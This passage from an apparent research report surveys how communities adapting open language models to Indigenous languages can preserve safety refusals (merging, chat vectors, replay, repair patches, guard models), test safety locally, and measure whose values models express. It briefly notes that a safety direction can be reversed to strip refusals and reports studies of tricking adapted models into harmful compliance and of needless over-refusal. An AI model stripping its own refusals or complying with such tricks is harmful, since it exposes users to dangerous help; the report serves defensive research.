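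The team chose these values because they gave the best average of Chichewa and English ability, and did not consider safety scores. Equal shares of 0.5 would have lowered the Chichewa average by only 1.4 points, so a community might be able to keep more of the safety training with little loss of Chichewa ability. But the team reports safety scores only for the 0.4 and 0.6 mixture.

### How much the merge recovered

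Zamir and colleagues compared the original instruction-tuned Gemma, the unmerged language expert and the merged model on three tests. BBQ contains questions that tempt a model to answer with a stereotype. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises veiled hate speech. RealToxicityPrompts gives a model the start of a passage and measures how toxic its continuation is, so a lower score is better. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the unmerged and original models the merge closed:

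share recovered = (merged − unmerged) / (original − unmerged)

| Māori model | Test | Original | Unmerged | Merged | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | BBQ | 59.34 | 45.80 | 55.39 | 71% |
| 4 billion parameters | ToxiGen | 81.49 | 43.30 | 79.47 | 95% |
| 4 billion parameters | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0.35 | 5.87 | 1.53 | 79% |
| 12 billion parameters | BBQ | 67.43 | 58.21 | 69.33 | 121% |
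| 12 billion parameters | ToxiGen | 86.17 | 60.11 | 86.49 | 101% |
| 12 billion parameters | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0.21 | 4.36 | 0.85 | 85% |

The larger merged model did slightly better than the original on two of the tests. But at both sizes, the merged model's toxicity score was still about four times the original's. The smaller Chichewa model recovered less than the Māori one, closing only 52 percent of the gap on BBQ.

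The language expert started from the pretrained Gemma, so it never had Google's safety training. Its poor scores reflect that absence rather than damage from learning Māori, and merging gave it some of that training for the first time. These results therefore don't show that merging can restore refusals weakened when a community fine-tunes an instruction-tuned version, because the BYOL experiment didn't test that case.

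The tests are also a poor match for what a Māori community would want to know. All three are in English and none includes a harmful request, so the scores don't show whether the merged model would refuse to explain how to make a weapon, in English or in Māori. The unmerged 4-billion-parameter model's ToxiGen score of 43 is also hard to interpret. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on yes-or-no questions, so the lower score suggests that the model often gives the same answer whatever the sentence contains.

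Zamir and colleagues think merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages, and they call for communities to develop new safety data that reflects local norms.

### Chat Vector and replies in the wrong language

The method comes from Taiwan, where Huang, Li and colleagues adapted Llama 2 to Traditional Chinese (*Chat Vector*, 2023). They subtracted the pretrained weights from those of Meta's chat version and called the difference a chat vector. They then added this vector to a model further pretrained on Chinese. In the BYOL formula, this means setting both α and β to 1, which applies the changes from Chinese pretraining and from chat training at full strength.

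Unlike the BYOL team, they tested safety in Chinese, the language they had adapted the model to. They gave each model 200 prompts in each of seven categories, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the 13-billion-parameter models.

| How the team built the model | Insults | Crime | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained version, continued pretraining, fine-tuning | 66.0 | 37.5 | 21.4 |
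| Chat version, continued pretraining, fine-tuning | 13.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |
| Pretrained version, continued pretraining, chat vector | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Pretrained version, continued pretraining, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

This comparison can help a community decide which version to download. Starting from the chat version produced a much safer model than starting from the pretrained version without adding the chat vector. Starting from the pretrained version and adding the chat vector after the Chinese training was safer still, probably because the Chinese training then had no chance to weaken the safety training. The team's fine-tuning data came from GPT-4 and from news translation and summarisation, and contained no safety set that could explain the last row.

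Adding the chat vector had a serious side effect in another Chinese model, whose only adaptation was continued pretraining. Just 21 percent of its answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese, and most of the rest were in English. Adding half the vector brought nearly all the answers back into Chinese, but the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.7 to 16.2 percent. The refusals and the habit of answering in English seem to have been hard to separate in that model.

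Fine-tuning on Chinese prompts and answers before adding half the vector solved both problems. The model then always answered in Chinese, and 0.4 percent of its answers were unsafe. The BYOL team also fine-tuned in the target language before merging, which probably helped its models in the same way. For a community reviving its language, a refusal in English is only a partial success, because it protects the user but switches at a sensitive moment to the language the community is trying to rely on less.

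Merging also requires the models' weights to correspond one to one. Developers often add tokens for a language that the original tokenizer splits into too many pieces, and the layers that handle tokens then differ in size from the original model's. Huang and colleagues had this problem with a Chinese version of Mistral and left those layers out of the merge.

A community can't calculate a chat vector if the upstream developer hasn't released a pretrained version, as with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, 2024) proposes ElChat for this situation. ElChat trains the chat version directly on plain text in the new language, then uses information from the original chat model to restore its ability to converse. Yamaguchi reports that ElChat preserved English ability and instruction-following better than the chat vector did,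 and that its safety was competitive.

### Protecting refusals during training

A community that starts from an instruction-tuned version can also try to keep the model's refusals from weakening during fine-tuning. The simplest way is to mix safety examples into the training data. These pair harmful requests with refusals. It also helps to include harmless requests that only sound dangerous, paired with proper answers.

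Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the loss of safety training as forgetting and compared six methods designed to prevent it. They first gave Llama 2 7B their own safety training, with 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on mathematics, film reviews or computer code. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, the model gave harmful answers to 66 percent of test requests.

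The most reliable method was dark experience replay. Before fine-tuning, the researchers ran the safe model on a few hundred safety examples and stored the score it gave to every possible next token. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model for moving away from those scores:

loss = task loss + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that, at the start of an answer to a harmful request, the safe model scores "I" (as in "I cannot") at 8 and "Sure" at 2. If training changes these scores to 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 9 + 4 = 13, and the penalty pushes the model back towards refusing. After mathematics training, the rate of harmful answers was 0.5 percent with replay and 66 percent without it, and the model solved 22 percent of the test problems with replay and 25 percent without it.

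The standard safety set had only 250 examples, 5 percent the size of the mathematics data. In a harder trial, with a tenth of the mathematics data replaced by harmful examples, cutting the safety set to 50 examples raised the rate of harmful answers only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent. A few speakers could write 50 examples in a week or two.

Replay also made the model refuse more than it should. In the trial with harmful data, the model turned down 14 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The grandmother in the earlier example, who asks how to prepare a bird for a feast, meets the same kind of refusal. With a method called learning without forgetting, which keeps the model's hidden states close to their original values on the new training data, the model refused only 3 percent of such requests. This method needs no safety examples,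 but it could make a new language harder to learn, since that requires the hidden states to change.

Replay may not work as well for a language project. All three tasks were small additions to a model that already knew English. The model's safety training was also brief compared with that of a commercial release, so it may have been unusually easy both to lose and to keep.

A more basic difficulty is that replay only preserves what the upstream model already does. In the study of Nigerian languages described earlier, Llama 3.3 70B refused none of the harmful Yoruba requests, so a community that replayed the model's stored scores on Yoruba requests would preserve that failure. The community could use replay to protect the English refusals, but it would have to write its own Yoruba refusals and train on them in the ordinary way.

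*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025) describes a method that selects the weights most important to the upstream model's existing abilities and shields them while the model trains on plain text in the new language. A version of this method performed consistently well on translation tasks used to measure instruction-following in the new language.

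*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tries to improve safety across languages by having a model learn from its own outputs. The researchers trained on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and also tested languages not used in training, including Swahili and Javanese. An upstream developer could use a method like this before release, so that every community adapting the model would start with more refusals to preserve.

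### Repairing a model afterwards

Some methods work on models that are already fine-tuned. They suit a community that likes its adapted model and can't afford to retrain it.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair LoRA adapters one layer at a time. For each layer, they subtract the pretrained weights from the instruction-tuned ones. This is the same difference that appears in the BYOL formula, and here it serves as a rough guide to the direction of safety training. They project the adapter's update onto that guide and calculate the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. A value near 1 means that the update fits the guide well. If the similarity falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they blend the update with the same layer from a second adapter, trained only on safety examples:

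merged update = α × task update + (1 − α) × safety update

Layers above the threshold stay unchanged. The safety adapter needs 100 to 2,500 examples, which can come from a public collection, and one adapter can repair many models built on the same upstream version. The repair itself runs on an ordinary processor.

After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 11.3 to 28.3 percent. Mixing safety examples into the training data, known as replay, held the rate to 12.5 percent, and the merging method SafeMERGE reduced it to 8.8 percent with no loss of accuracy in mathematics. Alssum and colleagues, however, found that replay did far better than a different merging method, which left the rate at 16 percent. The two studies don't settle which family of methods is best, but both show that a few hundred safety examples can prevent most of the damage from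 a narrow English task. Learning a language changes a model more broadly, so many layers might fall below a threshold chosen for mathematics, and blending them all could remove some of the language the model had learned.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, use an even smaller patch. They calculate a safety direction from the upstream model's hidden states, much as other researchers calculated the refusal direction. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a list of numbers v. The patch then changes a layer's weights W by:

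ΔW = λ × v(vᵀW)

The patch multiplies the part of the layer's output that lies along v, the safety direction, by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, that part becomes 20 percent stronger. Finding the direction takes one or two minutes on a single older data-centre chip. The patch is stored as a small adapter, so a community could attach it, test the model and remove it again.

On eight public models derived from Llama 3.2 1B, safety scores had fallen by an average of 4.9 points compared with Meta's instruction-tuned version, and the patch raised them by 8.5. The patch worked less well on models based on Qwen3 1.7B, which already refused too many harmless requests. Their gains in safety tended to come with more unnecessary refusals or lower general ability. The test prompts came from the same collections as the prompts used to find the direction, so the results probably overstate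 the patch's benefit. Anyone who has the direction can also misuse it by reversing it to remove refusals.

The patch is limited for languages with little text because it strengthens a signal that must already be present. Oppong and colleagues found very little of this signal in Twi, Hausa and Amharic, so increasing it by a fifth would still leave very little.

### Leaving the weights alone

A guard model is a separate program that labels a user's request or another model's answer as safe or unsafe, so that other software can block unsafe text. A community could add one to any adapted model and replace the guard without changing the model. Zamir and colleagues suggest guards for single languages or small language families as a more controllable alternative to further training.

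NVIDIA has built a safety dataset for nine widely spoken languages. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) started with an English safety dataset and used a language model to pick out the examples tied to a particular culture. Another model rewrote these for each target culture, changing names, food, festivals and stereotyped groups. The team then used Google Translate to translate the results into the target language. The final dataset has 386,661 examples, and no person wrote or labelled the cultural versions.

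The cultural rewriting made little difference. A guard trained on plain translations averaged 81.7 across eight sets of tests, and one trained on the rewritten examples averaged 82.8. The team noticed that some rewrites were superficial or changed nothing.

A deeper limit of the method is that its filter, while catching mistakes, also discards every case in which two cultures disagree about what is harmful. A panel of language models judged whether each rewrite was safe, and the team kept the example only if the label matched the original English one. For example, an English sentence that names someone who has recently died would count as safe. If a rewrite for one of the Aboriginal communities that avoid such names was labeled "unsafe", the filter would discard it. A guard trained on the remaining examples learns to apply the rules behind the English labels in local settings, so a community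 that wants its own rules has to write and label examples itself.

A guard can also only block. If the assistant underneath refuses to help the grandmother with her bird, no guard can make it answer.

Translation is another way to leave the upstream model unchanged. Zamir and colleagues recommend it for languages with fewer than 5 million words online, which would include Kwak'wala. Software translates the user's question into English, an unmodified model answers, and the software translates the answer back. GPT-4o's accuracy on a general-knowledge test in Inuktitut rose by almost 15 points when the questions were translated first. The model keeps its safety training because nobody retrains it, and it receives requests in English, where its refusals work best. It also keeps all its other behavior. A mistranslation could make a harmful request look innocent or an innocent one look harmful,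 and the team did not test for either. Their translator was also trained on 1.3 million paired sentences from Nunavut's parliamentary record, an amount hardly any other Indigenous language could match.

The table compares the main options for a community. "Both versions" means the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the upstream model.

| Remedy | What it needs | Added cost | Evidence on safety |
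|---|---|---|---|
| Merging the whole model | Both versions | Very low; no training | Huang and colleagues tested it in Chinese; Zamir and colleagues tested bias and toxicity in English |
| Replay of safety examples | 50 to 250 examples and the upstream model's scores | Low; slightly longer training | Strong on narrow tasks, with more needless refusals (Alssum and colleagues) |
| Merging selected layers | Both versions and 100 to 2,500 safety examples | Low; one reusable safety adapter | Strong on narrow tasks (Djuhera and colleagues) |
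| Safety direction patch | Instruction-tuned version and several thousand prompts | Minutes | Good for Llama, mixed for Qwen (Han and Takahashi) |
| Guard model | Many labelled examples in the language | High to build; a second model to run | Good in major languages; weak on local norms (Joshi and colleagues) |

For most communities, the sensible order would be to first adapt the pretrained version, then fine-tune it on prompts and answers in their own language, including some locally written refusals, and finally merge in the instruction-tuned version. The Chinese results support this order, but nobody has yet tested the whole sequence on an Indigenous language.

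### Safety tests in the community's own language

No published study appears to have tested whether an adapted model refuses harmful requests in Māori, Chichewa or any of the other Indigenous languages whose projects this report describes. The BYOL team had the money and translators to do this, but used only English tests.

Such tests exist for other languages besides Chinese. Hawkins and colleagues tested fine-tuned models in eight languages other than English, though they measured damage and didn't try to repair it. Azmi and colleagues used LoRA to give Sailor2, an open model for South-East Asian languages, extra safety training on Indonesian examples. They then compared it with the original on their own Indonesian safety test, and used general Indonesian tests to check whether it had lost other abilities. They had to leave out Minangkabau because the model didn't support it, and most Indigenous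 languages are in the same position.

The most useful example for a small community to follow is the Basque safety test in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025). Its 50 prompts cover self-harm, drugs, child exploitation, terrorism and explicit content. Some are plainly unsafe and others only look unsafe, so the test measures needless refusals as well as harmful answers. The researchers adapted the prompts to Basque circumstances and translated them into English to compare the two languages. Three members of the team judged the answers by hand, agreeing on about 97 percent of responses to unsafe prompts. The researchers also used a Basque version of BBQ, the bias test that the BYOL team ran only in English.

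Fifty prompts are too few to distinguish two models with similar scores, but they could reveal a model that refuses everything or nothing. A language organisation could write them in a few days and choose its own categories.

A community would also have to decide what a good refusal looks like. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, uses separate rubrics for safety, helpfulness and quality. The safety rubric includes local guidelines on topics sensitive in West Africa and allows refusals in any language. Under the quality rubric, answers lose marks for switching to English unnecessarily, and refusals should acknowledge the request before declining it. A merged model that refused a dangerous request in curt English would therefore pass the safety rubric but score badly on quality. The study used Google's Gemini as the judge. A community would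 have to check Gemini's judgments against those of its own speakers, because software has proved unreliable at judging answers in some African languages.

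## Whose values does an adapted model express when tested?

A model can refuse every dangerous request and still give advice that nobody in the community would give. Most questions people ask an assistant involve no danger, such as whether a son should leave his parents for a better job in the city. In this research, a model's "values" are the pattern in its answers to such questions. Researchers can compare that pattern with people's answers without settling whether the model believes anything.

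### Turning answers into a score

The usual source of human answers is the World Values Survey, in which people in about 120 countries answer hundreds of questions every five years. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced ten of these questions to two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Researchers can plot each country as a point on these scales, and can plot a model the same way from its answers to the same ten questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which five GPT models all fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whichever country the prompt named.

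A map of averages hides disagreement, because a country split evenly between two extremes can have the same average as one where everyone chooses the middle option. Another method captures the full spread of answers by comparing the probability the model gives each option with the percentage of people who chose it.

Take an invented survey item: "Adult children should live near their parents, even if it costs them a better job." In the community, 80 percent agree. In the upstream developer's country, 30 percent do. The model gives "agree" a probability of 40 percent. The similarity between two sets of answers, P and Q, is:

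similarity = 1 − √(H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)])

Here M is the average of P and Q, and H measures how evenly a set of answers is spread (the sum of −p × log₂ p over the options). A score of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no overlap. For the model and the community, M is 60 percent agreement, so:

similarity = 1 − √(0.971 − ½[0.722 + 0.971]) = 1 − √0.125 ≈ 0.65

The same sum gives a similarity of 0.91 between the model and the developer's country. Subtracting this from the earlier figure gives −0.26, which is negative because the model leans towards the developer's country. The similarity between the two populations is 0.56, so the largest possible lean on this item is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. The model's lean is about 60 percent of that maximum.

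On this score, a model can seem to move towards a community just by becoming less decided. A model that answered by coin toss would have a similarity of 0.73 to the community, higher than the 0.65 above, and its lean would be about 20 percent instead of 60.

Other tests don't use surveys. In some, the model reads a description of a small social situation and judges whether a person behaved acceptably. The correct answers come from interviews in the country concerned. In others, people write with the help of a writing assistant, and researchers examine the text.

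### Six models built for India

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) used all of these methods in *Fluent but Foreign* to compare six models built for Indian users with six global ones. Most of the models had 7 to 24 billion parameters, but the global group also included OpenAI's larger GPT-4o. The United States was the comparison country throughout.

On the map, no model landed in the same quarter as India. When the researchers asked the questions plainly in English, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian models were. Under some other prompts, Sarvam-M, the largest Indian model, came closer to India than the United States is, but Mistral 3.1, the French model that Sarvam-M's developers had adapted, was closer still.

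Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global ones about 20 percent closer to India and the Indian ones only 6 percent. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 percent closer to India, but mainly because they moved towards the United States, which also brought them nearer to India.

The opinion test used 94 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, chosen because Indians and Americans answer them differently. Three Indian models leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the other three showed no clear lean. For example, 53 percent of Indians said military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern, and 17 percent called it very bad. Sarvam-M put 98 percent of its probability on "very bad", the answer 63 percent of Americans gave. Many people would prefer the model's answer to the Indian majority's,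 so a low score, which indicates a difference from national opinion, is not necessarily a fault.

On the opinion questions, however, four of the six Indian models came closer to Indian answers than American respondents did. Those four had average similarities between 0.54 and 0.61, compared with 0.48 for the Americans. The researchers had picked questions on which the two countries disagree, which makes 0.48 easy to exceed. Even so, the finding that Americans are closer to Indian values than any Indian model holds for the map but not for these questions.

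#### Before and after regional training

For four of the Indian models, the researchers also tested the upstream model. The table shows how scores changed from the upstream model to the Indian one, with questions in English and no special prompt. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers to 46 questions about Indian customs and 29 scenarios about Indian etiquette.

| Upstream model → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | Indian customs | Indian etiquette |
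|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81 → 79 | 61 → 35 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta 8B | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50 → 53 | 48 → 38 |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57 → 52 | 36 → 36 |
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra 7B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57 → 45 | 36 → 37 |

Accuracy on Indian customs fell in three of the four pairs. On etiquette, Sarvam-M lost nearly all of Mistral's advantage over guessing, which would score 33 percent. In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral correctly classified this as unacceptable, but Sarvam-M classified it as acceptable.

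The opinion results fit the paper's pessimistic conclusion less well. Similarity to both Indian and American opinion rose in all four pairs, and the lean towards the United States shrank in three. Models that had become less one-sided would produce this pattern, as the coin toss did, so the rise in similarity to Indian opinion is weak evidence that the models had absorbed Indian views.

The comparison also mixes the effects of Hindi training with differences in instruction tuning. Agarwal and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned upstream versions, but Indian developers often started from the pretrained ones. A fall in the etiquette score could therefore have happened because Hindi training damaged what the model knew, or because the Indian developers' instruction tuning was weaker than the upstream company's.

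#### What people wrote with the models' help

In the last test, 115 Indian participants wrote about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and drafted an email asking their boss for a holiday. One group wrote alone, one with suggestions from GPT-4o, and one with suggestions from Sarvam-M. A fourth group used Sarvam-M after the researchers told it that the user was Indian.

For food and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It did suggest Diwali as a festival, where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But it suggested a barbecue, an American Independence Day custom, to a participant who had chosen India's Independence Day. Once the input identified the user as Indian, all the model's first suggestions were Indian, but it described them in the language of a travel brochure, with "spices that tell a story".

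The finished essays differed less than these examples suggest. Essays written with Sarvam-M scored 0.575 for similarity in meaning to essays that Indians wrote alone, and essays written with GPT-4o scored 0.559. Participants could reject the models' suggestions, and the gap may be small because many did. An adapted model's defaults probably matter more to a learner with few other sources than to a fluent adult writing about a familiar topic such as dinner.

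### Do other studies agree?

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes a wider comparison, covering ten models and six countries. It used questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, and 15 native speakers rated the longer answers. Two of the models were adaptations of Meta's Llama 3 8B, one for Thai and one for the Nordic languages. The Thai model answered 45.8 percent of the Thai questions correctly, compared with 47.1 percent for Llama 3. The Nordic model scored 61.4 percent on the Norwegian questions, compared with 62.4 percent for Llama 3. These gaps are too small to show that adaptation lowered the scores, and they give no sign that it raised them.

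In the raters' scores, greater fluency did not always come with a better cultural fit. On a five-point scale, the Thai model was much more fluent in Thai than Llama 3 (3.0 against 1.0) but fitted Thai culture slightly less well (3.0 against 3.5). With only 15 raters across six countries, a half-point difference is weak evidence. In Norwegian, the Nordic model scored lower than Llama 3 on both fluency and cultural fit.

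Local training on a larger scale did better. HyperClovaX, which the Korean company Naver trained mainly on large collections of Korean text, answered 71.7 percent of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 55.9 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2 72B. GPT-4o scored 87.6 percent, so general investment in a model can outweigh a lack of local focus.

Chae and colleagues also tried to trick the smaller models into answering harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied in 15.6 percent of attempts, and the Thai and Nordic models complied two to three times as often. Both had gone through continued pretraining, which could have weakened the refusals Meta trained into Llama 3. But if their developers began from the pretrained Llama 3, the models may never have learned those refusals.

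These exams measure knowledge of a country, which is different from sharing its values. A model can know that Thais avoid touching a stranger's head and still give advice that ignores this. Yao, Hwang and colleagues measured values more directly in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026). Their dataset, Re³Culture, contains questionnaire responses and longer answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They compared these people's answers with those of three kinds of model: general ones from companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, regional ones built for Japanese, Korean or South-East Asian users, and 22 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B that they had tuned with LoRA, each for a single country.

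The models matched the participants poorly when they were not told to adopt a culture. Asking them to answer as a member of the culture improved the match for all three kinds of model on the values questionnaire, but a random group of participants still resembled the whole sample much more closely than any kind of model did. The models also varied less than the people they imitated. Their answers were closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people, which is a particular problem for a language project that relies on its elders.

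All three studies found that building or tuning a model for a place does not ensure that it answers as people there would. Naming the culture in the prompt helped considerably in the Re³Culture comparison but hardly at all in the Indian opinion test, possibly because newer and larger general models are better at taking on a role. The benefit also varied by test, since the same prompts did not consistently improve the models' longer answers to concrete situations.

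*Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026), however, found that further instruction tuning in the local language mostly improved models' ability to tell which stereotypes people in the United States, the Netherlands and China would recognise. On a scale from 0 to 1, one Dutch dataset raised a Qwen model's score from 0.21 to 0.31. But part of the gain may have come from weakened safety training, which could have been stopping the models from dealing frankly with offensive sentences.

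*PLURAL* (2026) turned survey answers into pairs of better and worse replies and trained models on them. Raters in India, Brazil and Japan found the resulting answers more representative of their national values than the untuned models' answers. The Indian models in *Fluent but Foreign* had mostly been trained in language. The contrast suggests that a developer who wants to change a model's values has to train for them specifically.

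### How outside values get in

Values can enter an adapted model at several stages, and a community has much more power over some of them than others.

Pretraining is the earliest influence on the values an adapted model expresses. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models, all now old, to answer a values questionnaire as average people from 20 countries. Its score compares how distinctive a country's values are with how far the models' answers are from them, so higher is better. The United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. Chinese models matched American values better than Chinese values. Scores rose with the share of web content in a country's main language, but the United States is so far ahead on both measures that it alone could account for much of the pattern.

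Agarwal and colleagues also blame pretraining, because a small amount of Hindi can't offset a web written mostly elsewhere. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) instead favours instruction tuning, arguing that developers are unlikely to have manipulated something as large and varied as the web. That argument isn't convincing, because web text already over-represents some countries without anyone manipulating it. A community can't change an upstream model's pretraining data, so it has to choose a different model or add its own text through continued pretraining, though few communities have enough text to shift the balance far.

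#### Borrowed prompts and answers

Translated instructions are much easier to avoid. The developers of three of the six Indian models machine-translated English prompts and answers into Hindi or other Indian languages, and the BYOL team did the same for most of its Māori examples. Translation leaves the assumptions in the text unchanged, so an answer on arranging a funeral may still begin with calling a funeral director, even in a community where relatives wash the body and sit with it for three days. A community can replace such examples completely if it has people with the time to write new ones.

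The model that wrote the training answers also matters. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models and tested them repeatedly with 550 questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o labelled each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in a three-billion-parameter Llama model, almost entirely within the first tenth of training. The researchers think the model picked up GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking a position. The same Llama model trained on Alpaca became 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly any more neutral.

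Both the Waikato and BYOL teams trained on Māori translations of Alpaca, so their models may have picked up opinions that nobody on either project chose. Removing the political questions might not prevent this. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that a model trained on another model's answers picked up that model's leanings even when the material contained no explicit opinion questions. A community's model trained only on a chatbot's arithmetic or grammar exercises could therefore still pick up some of the chatbot's views.

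#### Upstream preference training

Preference training brings in the tastes of whoever judged which answers were better. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the judges in an early and influential project were not representative and that the data were almost entirely in English.

Preference training may matter less than its name suggests. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in a standard dataset usually express similar values, so preference training seldom overturns the values set by supervised fine-tuning. The size of the effect depends on the method, and on climate change, one method raised supportive answers by 27 points and another by only 1.

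A community can avoid the upstream developer's preference training by starting from the pretrained version of a model. But merging in the instruction-tuned version to recover its refusals, as BYOL did, also brings back some of what else the tuning taught, because the merging formula can't separate a refusal to explain bomb-making from an opinion about how to raise children.

#### Resetting a lean

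Fine-tuning can change opinions a model already expresses. Liu and colleagues used American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers. They trained 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures, from entirely Republican answers to entirely Democratic ones, then trained each copy again. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought all 11 back to balance, however far they had leaned. Preference training on an even mixture left most of the lean in place, and removing a strong lean with this method required a mixture with a clear majority of answers from the other side.

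A community's best chance to change a model's values is therefore probably supervised fine-tuning on its own examples. The experiment used multiple-choice questions in English, so it is only a rough guide to how a model would talk about mourning in Kwak'wala. The effect was also weaker on questions that the training examples didn't cover, and a community can't write examples about everything.

Training also exaggerated majorities. If 70 percent of the examples favoured one group, the model favoured that group more than 70 percent of the time on the questions it had trained on. Suppose seven of ten elders think that outsiders may learn a certain song, and the community writes its examples in that proportion. The model may then almost always answer yes and rarely express the view of the three who disagree. Letting the models reason before they answered reduced the exaggeration. *Aligned but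 Flattened* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which models lost some of a country's internal diversity as they came to match its survey answers.

### What the measures miss

National surveys are a poor standard for an Indigenous people. Suppose a people makes up 2 percent of a country's population, and 90 percent of them agree with a statement that 30 percent of everyone else accepts. The national figure is:

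0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 30 = 31.2 percent

A model that agrees 31 percent of the time would match the national figure exactly but be wrong about that people. A representative survey of 2,000 would include only about 40 of them, too few for a reliable separate figure. The choice of test languages is another limit. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests recent models with 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, all major ones such as Arabic, Hindi and Spanish.

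Even within larger populations, averages hide large differences between groups. In Re³Culture, the typical gap between demographic groups in the same country was 0.31 on the values questionnaire, nearly as large as the 0.35 gap between countries.

The survey questions may not fit a community's values. One of the ten questions used to build the cultural map asks how important God is in the respondent's life. An elder whose obligations are to her ancestors and a river might answer "not very", which would place her closer to secular Sweden on the map.

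Questionnaires are also poor predictors of what people would do. Yao and colleagues used each participant's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Priorities changed with the subject, as participants gave conformity more weight than independence in questions of law and rights, but much less in decisions about their own lives. A language model sorted the participants' stated values into categories, and its mistakes may have lowered the 53 percent. Still, if a questionnaire hardly predicts what its own respondents would put first, a model that reproduces their answers could easily give advice they would reject.

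People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Two Re³Culture participants, one from Singapore and one from China, wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accuracy, and the Chinese participant about public order. A multiple-choice test would give a model the same score against either of them, although the two would probably disagree about a true story that caused a panic.

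Scores also change with the wording of the question. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), by Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Across seven models, naming the country usually improved results by more than 10 percentage points compared with using the language alone, and by 68 points for one model in Bengali. Naming the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

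A teenager who writes to an assistant in her own language won't start by saying which people she belongs to. A test that names her people in every prompt could therefore overstate how well the assistant will work for her. The community could add that information to every conversation automatically, but the assistant might then write in the travel-brochure style that Sarvam-M produced.

None of these studies measured a community-governed model's values before and after adaptation or compared a model's answers with those of an Indigenous people. It is therefore still unknown how far community control changes the values a model expresses.

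A community could run such a test without a large laboratory. It would write its own questions, including situations like the grandmother's, ask its members for their answers and reasons, and put the same questions to the upstream and adapted models. Members who don't speak the language fluently could take part, since they also have views on mourning and family. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that local organisations maintain small, regularly updated collections of questions and norms for this purpose, and decide who may use them.

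The answers would themselves be Indigenous data, and the community would have good reason to keep them private. If it published them, a company could train its next model on them, and that model would score well on the test even if its advice had not improved.

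## Who should decide what the adapted model refuses and values?

A community that asks a model its own questions will probably find answers it wants to change. Its right to make a change is easier to defend when the change concerns only its own members and knowledge than when it could expose outsiders to harm.

### Where upstream rules and community norms conflict

A community may want its model to refuse more than the upstream model does. In the earlier example, only certain families are allowed to describe a mourning ceremony, but the assistant described it to a teenager who asked. The upstream developer had no reason to train a refusal, because a question about a funeral doesn't look dangerous. Adding a refusal is awkward because the right response depends on who is asking, and a language model can't check a user's ancestry. The community could have the model refuse everyone and name a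 person to ask instead, or have the software around the model require a login before it retrieves the text.

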